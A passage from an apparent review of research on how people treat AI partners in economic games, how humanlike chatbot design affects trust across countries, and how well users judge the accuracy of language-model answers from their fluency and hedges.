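Most of these experiments measured effects soon after a short session. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the effects last or build up over months of use, and that some people may practise patience with a chatbot instead. Messaging apps were already encouraging short, direct messages before chatbots became popular, so a study that found people becoming curter over the years wouldn't show which technology was responsible.

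## Fairness and cooperation in economic games with AI partners

Typing "please" takes almost no effort, so a polite message is weak evidence that someone feels they owe a machine anything. Economic games are a stricter test because treating the other player well costs real money. The players' choices decide how much each of them takes home.

### Three games

In the dictator game, one player gets £10 and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about money gives nothing. In practice, few people are that selfish, and most think an equal split is right.

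In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a split of the £10, and if the second player refuses it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money would accept £1, but many people turn down low offers, giving up money to punish unfairness. The first player may make a fair offer just to avoid a refusal, so the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse, is a cleaner test of generosity.

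In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, used these payoffs, in points that they converted into pounds:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 each | You get 1, partner gets 8 |
| You defect | You get 8, partner gets 1 | 3 each |

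Whatever the partner does, you earn more by defecting. But two cooperators earn more than two defectors.

Players in economic games are usually anonymous and often play only once, so they can't build a reputation or take revenge. If they still cooperate, they probably have some sense of fairness or obligation towards the other player. If CASA is right that people automatically apply social rules to computers, they should treat a machine partner as well as a human one.

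### Expecting cooperation without returning it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which Americans played against another person or an AI. The AI was not a language model. The researchers said it was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and in the main experiments they made it cooperate as often as people had in the same role.

People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to take advantage. To separate these reasons, the study also had participants predict their partner's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% expected a human partner to cooperate and 52% expected the AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. But 49% cooperated with a person and only 36% with the AI. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated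 with a person and 54% with the AI.

The prisoner's dilemma result alone is weak evidence because each group had about 100 people. The 13-point gap is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Other games had clearer results. In a trust game, 75% of players repaid a person who had taken a risk on them, but only 34% repaid an AI that had done the same.

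The researchers also designed a "reciprocity game", in which the partner takes a risk without any chance of gaining from it. The player can then take $2 and leave the partner with nothing, or take $1 and leave the partner $1. 43% of players shared with a human partner, compared with 22% with an AI partner.

So people's expectations of a partner largely carried over to the AI, while their sense of obligation was much weaker. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe a simple formula that helps to show how this can happen. For someone who gives less than the social norm:

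satisfaction = money kept − g × (norm − amount given)²

Here g is how strongly the person wants to follow the norm. In a £10 dictator game with a norm of £5, someone with a g of 0.5 is most satisfied giving £4, while someone with a g of 0.1 is most satisfied giving nothing. A person who knows the norm could have a high g towards people but a low one towards machines.

Karpus and colleagues tested whether participants just wanted to beat the machine. They used a game called Stag Hunt, in which betraying a cooperative partner earned a player $1 instead of $2 but left the partner with nothing. A player who mainly wanted to win would betray the AI, but 80% cooperated with it. With a human partner, 86% cooperated, and chance could explain the difference.

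### What people expect of a language model

People may expect something different from ChatGPT than from an AI that researchers describe as humanlike. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3. If everyone guesses at random, the average is about 50, so the target is about 33. If everyone works that out and chooses 33, the target falls to 22, and repeating this reasoning eventually lowers it to zero.

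The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Eleven chose zero against the models, compared with three against people. Six of the 11 explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize, although the prize was fixed at £3 and cooperation could not increase it.

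All the students played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they understood the game better by then. When the researchers left out the one session that began with the human version of this game, the gap shrank from six points to about four, which could be due to chance.

ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both now long out of date, each chose 50, so the students who expected perfect reasoning from them were wrong. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two players who both choose 50.

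### Does it matter who gets the machine's money?

An AI can't spend its winnings, so people may see no harm in taking them. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested this explanation by varying what happened to the machine's money. Their 1,198 American participants played either a dictator game or a game in which the partner moved first. The deciding players repeatedly chose between a split that favoured themselves and a less selfish one.

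| Partner, and who got the partner's money | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| A person, who kept it | 29.9% |
| A machine, with the money going to an uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14.5% |
| A machine, which kept it | 13.4% |
| A machine, with the money going to nobody | 9.4% |

When the machine's money went to a person, the gap between the bottom and top rows shrank by about 70%. Much of the harsher treatment of machines seems to come from the belief that it hurts nobody. People who weren't told where the money went behaved much as if the machine kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people believe whatever suits them about where it goes. This matters because 132 of the 160 earlier studies they examined gave participants no information about the machine's payoffs.

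A gap of about six points remained even when a person received the money. Dvorak and colleagues found a similar gap when an early version of ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who received the resulting payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% of players cooperated when the other person decided and 49% when ChatGPT decided for that person. Average offers in the ultimatum game fell from 4.81 to 4.53 points out of 10.

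These players made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. Proposers might also have offered ChatGPT less because they expected it to accept less, which it did. Participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people, so lower expectations may explain part of the drop in cooperation. Players who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as they did towards people.

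People might also treat a machine badly because they think its money goes to a company. In some of their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for an institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the trust game. But in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people were noticeably more generous when the machine's money went to a person, even if that person was the programmer. The two studies used different games, so this evidence is indirect. A direct test would use a single game and vary whether the same machine's winnings went to a company, a named person or nobody.

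### Guilt, and a comparison with Japan

Players who exploited the AI in the reciprocity game reported less guilt than players who exploited a person. They rated their feelings only after the game, so the lower guilt may not have caused their choice. This explanation also overlaps with the first, since people have less reason to feel guilty if they think nobody lost anything.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a person and 42% with the AI. Across the two games, Japanese players who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

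The AI's points didn't benefit any human in either country, so the lack of a human owner can't by itself explain why Americans exploited the AI more than Japanese players did. The guilt ratings fit the pattern better, but they are only a correlation. Japanese players may also have been more likely to imagine a person behind the machine. Across all the games combined, their cooperation was 8 points lower with the AI than with humans, and the sample was too small to tell whether that was chance, so the study doesn't show that people in Japan treat machines and humans exactly alike. The evidence that Japanese players exploited the AI less than Americans did is stronger, though it comes mainly from the trust game.

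### What a model may do on someone's behalf

People also have views on how a model should behave when it handles someone else's money. In their first experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate 11 ways of splitting £10 in the dictator game, from giving nothing to giving everything. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and the other half read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. To measure shared norms rather than private opinions, the researchers paid participants a bonus for matching the most common answer in their group.

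Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but the eight splits that gave the recipient £7 or less all got lower ratings when a model had chosen them. The biggest gap, for giving £4, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scale had four possible answers, so this is about a third of the distance from one answer to the next.

Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that people expect a model not to be ungenerous when its decision is final. The gap was indeed larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. But an equal split, which isn't ungenerous, also scored 0.20 lower when a model chose it. People probably disapproved partly because the decision was left to a model at all.

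In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it is to refuse various offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they considered it about as appropriate for a model acting for someone to refuse as for a person. So people seem to accept a model enforcing fairness, even though they judge it more strictly than a person when it shares money.

Participants considered it no more acceptable to refuse a stingy offer from the model than one from a person. But they were more accepting of refusing an offer of 6 or more out of 10 when it came from the model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person the model works for. This is a puzzling reason to refuse, because if the model offers 8 out of 10, a refusal leaves that person with nothing instead of 2.

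These ratings measure what people think others would approve of, which may differ from how people behave. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people played repeatedly and were more likely to refuse low offers from an AI than from a person, but less likely to refuse generous ones. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, the lowest offer people would accept was nearly the same from ChatGPT (4.17 points) as from a person (4.12).

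### Playing repeatedly and talking first

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied a newer model, GPT-5.2, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 participants. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. People cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, and in 84% when they could chat with it once before the first round. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the model.

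The experiment had no group that played against people without chatting, so it can't show whether chatting removed a bias against the machine or whether players had no such bias in this game to begin with.

Repeated play also gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 37. Over five rounds, the average length of a game, steady mutual cooperation earns 150 points, while constant defection against a partner that retaliates earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, likewise report that rewards and punishments help people cooperate with partners they assume are machines.

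When players could chat before every round, their most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% used it against people and nobody used it against GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation was more common with the model, at 40% compared with 15%. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so players seldom had anything to retaliate against, and the difference may not show greater kindness to the model. A game with a known last round would be a harder test of whether players feel obliged to cooperate with the model, because they could betray it in that round without losing anything later.

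## Does a more humanlike chatbot win more trust? A study in ten countries

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people cooperated much more with GPT-5.2 when they could chat with it first. If conversation makes people more willing to rely on a machine, a chatbot that talks more like a person might win even more trust. Companies have a commercial reason to build such chatbots, and many researchers fear that users will trust these chatbots too much.

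Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested this in two studies with 3,500 people. A more humanlike design made the chatbot seem more human, but people didn't trust it with more money.

### Three-quarters of users rated the chatbot conscious

In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for four to five minutes between August and October 2024. They talked in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. They knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human.

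Afterwards, people rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales. On the scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike", 68% chose one of the two most humanlike answers. The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The two methods gave very different results:

| Quality | Gave the chatbot a high rating | Mentioned it in their own words |
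|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |

In their own words, people most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These shares are approximate, because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two researchers who sorted 100 people's answers by hand often disagreed with each other. But even if the model missed half of the mentions of consciousness, only about 1% of people would have mentioned it.

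Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the rating questions may have prompted people to endorse qualities they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat and is asked to rate how conscious the chatbot was may tick a 4 to mean that it seemed alert and followed what they said.

But answers to the open question can't rule out that people believe the chatbot is conscious. Participants were asked what made the chatbot seem human, and they would more naturally mention something they could observe, such as a quick and fitting reply, than a conclusion they had drawn from it.

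Another study, which used a different scale, got very different results. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 Americans rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). 43% chose 1, and half chose 6 or lower. The wording may explain part of the difference from the ten-country study, because "conscious experiences" is less likely to be read as meaning "alert". The participants also differed, and the Americans hadn't just had a friendly chat with the model.

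*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that people can use the same words about a chatbot's consciousness to express different states of mind. Some may be playing along, but *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that a significant number of users may really mean it. To tell these groups apart, researchers could ask what people think follows from their rating, such as whether deleting the chatbot would be wrong.

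### Making the chatbot more humanlike

The second study included 2,400 people, 400 each from the US, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers again used GPT-4o and told everyone that they were talking to a language model. They varied two things:

| | Less humanlike | More humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A robot emoji, and fast, uniform replies in a neutral tone | A human emoji, a name such as Alex, and informal replies of varying speed and length |
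| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, with social follow-up questions and a style adapted to the user |

Combining these gave four versions of the chatbot, and about 600 people talked to each.

People rated the most humanlike version of the chatbot 0.386 points more humanlike than the least humanlike one on a scale from 1 to 5 (d ≈ 0.32). Changing only the design raised the rating by 0.204 points, and changing only the sociability raised it by 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. Neither change made the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

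The paper's abstract describes the increase in human-likeness as reliable across all the countries. In the results for individual countries, however, the most humanlike version had a statistically significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the US.

People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25). This doesn't necessarily mean they enjoyed the conversation more. The sociable chatbot asked follow-up questions, which invite answers. It also wrote longer replies, and people may have matched its length.

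### Did people trust it with more money?

Karpus and colleagues used a trust game to find out whether people repay an AI that has taken a risk on them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the person took the risk.

Each participant got 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. If someone sends x points and the AI returns y, the person ends up with:

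points = 100 − x + y

| Points sent | Points the AI receives | Result if the AI returns half | Result if the AI returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| 100 | 300 | 150 | 0 |

Participants gain by sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives. The researchers told them that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points, so sending a lot was risky. If a humanlike manner creates trust, they should have sent more to the most humanlike chatbot.

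People didn't show more trust in the most humanlike version of the chatbot than in the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). They didn't say they trusted it significantly more either.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check that they hadn't missed an effect. They chose a d of 0.20 as the smallest effect they would care about, then tested separately whether the true effect was above −0.20 and whether it was below 0.20. If both tests succeed, the researchers can conclude that any effect is smaller than 0.20 in either direction.

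The size of the groups makes this possible. With 600 people per group, the typical random error in d is about √(2/600), or 0.058. The plausible range for this kind of test is 1.645 times that error on either side of the result:

0.002 ± 1.645 × 0.058 ≈ −0.09 to 0.10

The whole range lies between −0.20 and 0.20. Heyselaar's replication of the politeness experiment had 66 people per group, too few to pass such a test.

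The equivalence test can't rule out a very small effect, such as a d of 0.05, and its limit of 0.20 is a judgement. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance, but because of an upload error they never formally registered it. All four did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, though they state that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

The game also measures only one kind of trust. Someone might trust a chatbot's cooking advice and still expect it to keep the points. Everett, Claessens and colleagues argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that there is more than one kind of trust in AI, and that trust varies between systems, people and contexts.

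### Brazil, Japan and other differences between countries

Opposite effects in different countries could average out to nearly zero. In Brazil, people who talked to more humanlike versions were more eager to use the chatbot again, saw it more as a friend and said they trusted it more. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but low sociability had the opposite effect on all three.

Both results are uncertain because each version had only about 100 people per country, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.40. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also compared three versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If human-likeness had no effect, about five of these would still be statistically significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

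They suggest that Japanese users may be used to humanlike machines and so quicker to notice when one seems fake. A simpler possibility is that the informal tone put people off. The version that did badly in Japan used slang and emojis but lacked the warmth that might have made them seem natural.

By contrast, *Bridging the trust gap*, an analysis of 40 publications, found that the link between anthropomorphism and trust was stronger in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. But it combined correlations, and people who like a chatbot may rate it as both more humanlike and more trustworthy even if making it more humanlike wouldn't raise their trust. "Eastern cultures" also covers many countries besides Japan.

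The first study found large differences between countries in how human the chatbot seemed. The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, compared with 3.29 in the US, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers noticed these two groups only after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate the gap. People in some countries may also choose high numbers more readily on any scale. This doesn't affect comparisons between chatbot versions within one country, because everyone there shares the same rating habits.

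Ratings also rose with age until roughly the late forties and then fell. A later preprint found lasting politeness to computers in a similar age range, 43 to 51, though the match could be a coincidence. How much people had used AI before made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots seem less human as people get used to them.

### Warmth and competence

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think trust stayed the same because the humanlike chatbot didn't seem more competent. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, so their results can help check this explanation.

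Their 115 participants, with an average age of 21, talked to Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and of competence. Each person used all nine combinations twice. The other 57 used versions that varied in two kinds of empathy: sharing the user's feelings, and understanding the user's thoughts and feelings. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges.

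| Change from minimal to maximal | Perceived human-likeness | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Sharing feelings | +0.49 | No significant change |
| Understanding thoughts and feelings | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem significantly more human. This is reassuring, since people have good reason to distrust a chatbot that gives visibly poor answers. But the incompetent chatbot in the experiment was instructed to be incompetent, and a chatbot's mistakes are often harder to spot in ordinary use.

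Similarly, people found the chatbot more human when they discussed relationships or their lifestyle than when they discussed biology or American history, but they didn't trust it more.

The small effect of warmth on trust that Kadambi and colleagues found seems to conflict with the ten-country study. They only asked people how much they trusted the chatbot, while the trust game in the ten-country study made people risk points. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who ran the ten-country study, also asked people about trust and found no significant overall increase, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the conflict.

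The design of the experiments probably matters more. Kadambi and colleagues' participants met both cold and warm versions, so they could compare them and may have guessed what the researchers were varying. In the ten-country project, each person met only one version. That project's coldest version may also have been warmer than Kadambi and colleagues'. In their experiment, 90% of the effect of warmth on trust came from raising warmth from minimal to medium. GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even its least humanlike version may already have had at least medium warmth.

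The expected effect is also small. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth raised trust by a bit less than half as much as it raised human-likeness. At that ratio, the 0.386-point increase in human-likeness in the ten-country study would raise stated trust by only about 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

Colombatto and colleagues' study of 410 Americans supports the distinction between what people say and what they do. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and they could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time.

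People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, but they weren't more likely to follow it. People who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to follow it. These are only correlations, and the questions were factual. Someone deciding whether to take a chatbot's advice about a friend might care more about whether it seems to have feelings.

### Humanlike and machine-like wording

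Sometimes a machine-like presentation wins more trust. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Each version of the article emphasized either risks or progress, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

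In articles about risks, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no special description. The humanlike description raised it by 0.28 points, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. In articles about progress, the machine-like description made almost no difference to trust. Perhaps readers wanted reassurance only when the article had worried them.

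"Precise" and "objective" are claims about competence, so the result fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that competence matters most for trust. Because a description of a warm but highly accurate chatbot might have worked just as well, the result doesn't show that people prefer machines to sound like machines.

In the second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The chatbot was either "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm style, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and gave short, factual replies. People felt more connected to Kai than to InfoBot, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. But they trusted Kai 0.15 points less, a difference that chance could explain.

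Earlier research had mixed results too. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, an analysis of 142 papers on text chatbots, found that humanlike features improved people's responses by an average of about 0.36 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. This average combines trust with outcomes such as liking and rapport, which may be easier to change. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed experiments on trust specifically, and several found no effect or an effect only under certain conditions.

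### Voice, long use and medical advice

The ten-country study tested short, typed conversations with a single model about everyday subjects. People had little reason to rely on the chatbot for anything important. Other research gives some idea of what might change in different circumstances.

Giving a chatbot a voice seems to affect how people judge it. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 1,530 American adults judged replies from a simulated language model. They found the system more humanlike, and its answers more accurate, when they got speech with the text rather than text alone. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) had also found, in an experiment with 2,165 people, that adding speech made a system seem more human. Reading an answer aloud doesn't make it more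 likely to be right, so the tendency to judge spoken answers as more accurate could mislead users. Whether the system called itself "I" or "the system" had no consistent effect in the 2026 experiment.

After long use, how much people depend on a chatbot may no longer match how much they enjoy it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding a pattern to its internal numbers, which gave them finer control than written instructions would. Warm versions used humour, simulated emotion and tried to build a relationship, while cold ones were formal and distant.

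At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the 20th session, this lead had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warm versions more helpful, but they reported relying on them 2.7 points more. This measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, so warmth may affect behaviour a little over time. Moderately warm versions created the most attachment, and the warmest ones put some people off.

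Other studies of prolonged use are harder to interpret. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week study in which people came to like a chatbot less, and a five-week study in which active users became more attached to one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it, but trust might lead to dependence or dependence to trust.

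GPT-4o is also an old model now. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones did more to build relationships with users. Extra warmth might have less effect on trust when a model is already very friendly. Newer models are also more capable, so people may trust them more however they talk. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust the personality of a chatbot based on the somewhat newer GPT-4.1. Participants' stated trust rose during the session, but no comparison group used a chatbot with a fixed personality, so the increase may have come from using the chatbot for a while.

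Human-likeness might matter more in medicine, where people are often worried and want to feel understood. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* reviewed four articles on the subject, all reporting that humanlike traits increase patients' trust. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* describes experiments in which empathetic replies from medical chatbots also increased trust, though less when the empathy seemed fake. Much of this evidence comes only from what people say about their trust.

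Accuracy also matters to patients. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 people judge 15 imaginary medical chats. On a seven-point scale, people trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less than the accurate advice. But they didn't always recognize inaccurate advice. In a chat about a headache with disturbed vision, 36% thought it was accurate. The researchers decided which advice was accurate without having a doctor check their decisions.

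## Judging whether a model is right by how it sounds

People who can't check an answer often judge it by how it sounds. This works fairly well between people. In Pulford and colleagues' experiment with suspects' faces, students chose better when they deferred to the more confident partner. Fluency and detail are useful signs too, because someone who knows little about a subject usually struggles to talk about it at length. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people judge a statement to be more accurate when it is easy to process, even if it has been made easy artificially.

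People also judge by what else a person can do. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly split a restaurant bill.

Both habits can fail with a language model. Models write fluently about almost anything, so an invented fact can come with as much detail as a real one. They can also succeed at a task people find hard and fail at one people find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident, wrong answer to a prompt that looks much the same.

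### Calibration

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. Suppose a user reads 100 answers from a chatbot and is 80% sure of each. If 80 are right, the user is perfectly calibrated. If only 60 are right, the user is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and acting on all 100 answers will lead to 40 mistakes instead of the expected 20.

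Confidence usually varies from answer to answer. Researchers therefore group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

For example, a user might be 80% sure of each of 50 answers, 60% of which are right, and 60% sure of each of another 50, 50% of which are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 percentage points.

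Even a perfectly calibrated user may have no idea which answers to doubt. If a model is right 60% of the time, for example, a user can be perfectly calibrated by being 60% sure of every answer. A second measure, called AUC, shows how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that the user was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling the answers apart perfectly gives 1.

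### Models' confidence and users' confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both measures to compare three models with 301 people in the US who read the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now very old, answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

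Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. If C had the highest probability, 46%, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

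Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers, and neither did the participants. They read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' confidence did so with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers, who wanted a wide range of model confidence, picked many questions that were hard for the models. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, so people who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

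In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations and the confidence they expressed. Long explanations typically had 115 words, short ones had 34, and the briefest version had about nine, giving only the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version.

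The phrase "I am not sure" considerably lowered people's confidence in a model's answers, so Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if such phrases matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which the two agreed, such as "I am not sure" when the internal confidence was low. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence. With such a chatbot, people might learn that its hedges reflect its confidence and do better still.

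The matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if you know a better one or can look it up.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations sounded too sure. People prefer detailed answers, so training on their preferences may favour convincing ones. And once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

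Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't reliably show whether it is right. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, and then by hedges in its wording. The percentages models stated were the worst calibrated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% and had little to do with how good their explanations were. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve.

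### Does "I'm not sure, but" help?

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The table gives the share of questions that people got right:

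| | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

People without the AI did best. About 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

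But few people would keep using an AI that was wrong half the time. The table allows a rough estimate of how accurate it would have to be to help. If the AI is right on a share p of questions, people who see it without hedges do as well as people without it when:

88.5p + 33.0(1 − p) = 77.9p + 64.7(1 − p)

By this calculation, the AI would start to help at an accuracy of about 75%, or about 58% if it used first-person hedges. Both figures assume that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way.

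The hedges helped even though they were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones. They seem to have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group still got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers should work better.

The improvement was statistically significant only for first-person hedges. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the word "I" made the difference. The wording might still matter, because people who saw first-person hedges were more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's own limitations (21% against 7%), while impersonal hedges can suggest that the question is hard.

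First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system again, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such hedges.

### How people read different hedges

Small changes in the wording of an answer can have a large effect on how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time.

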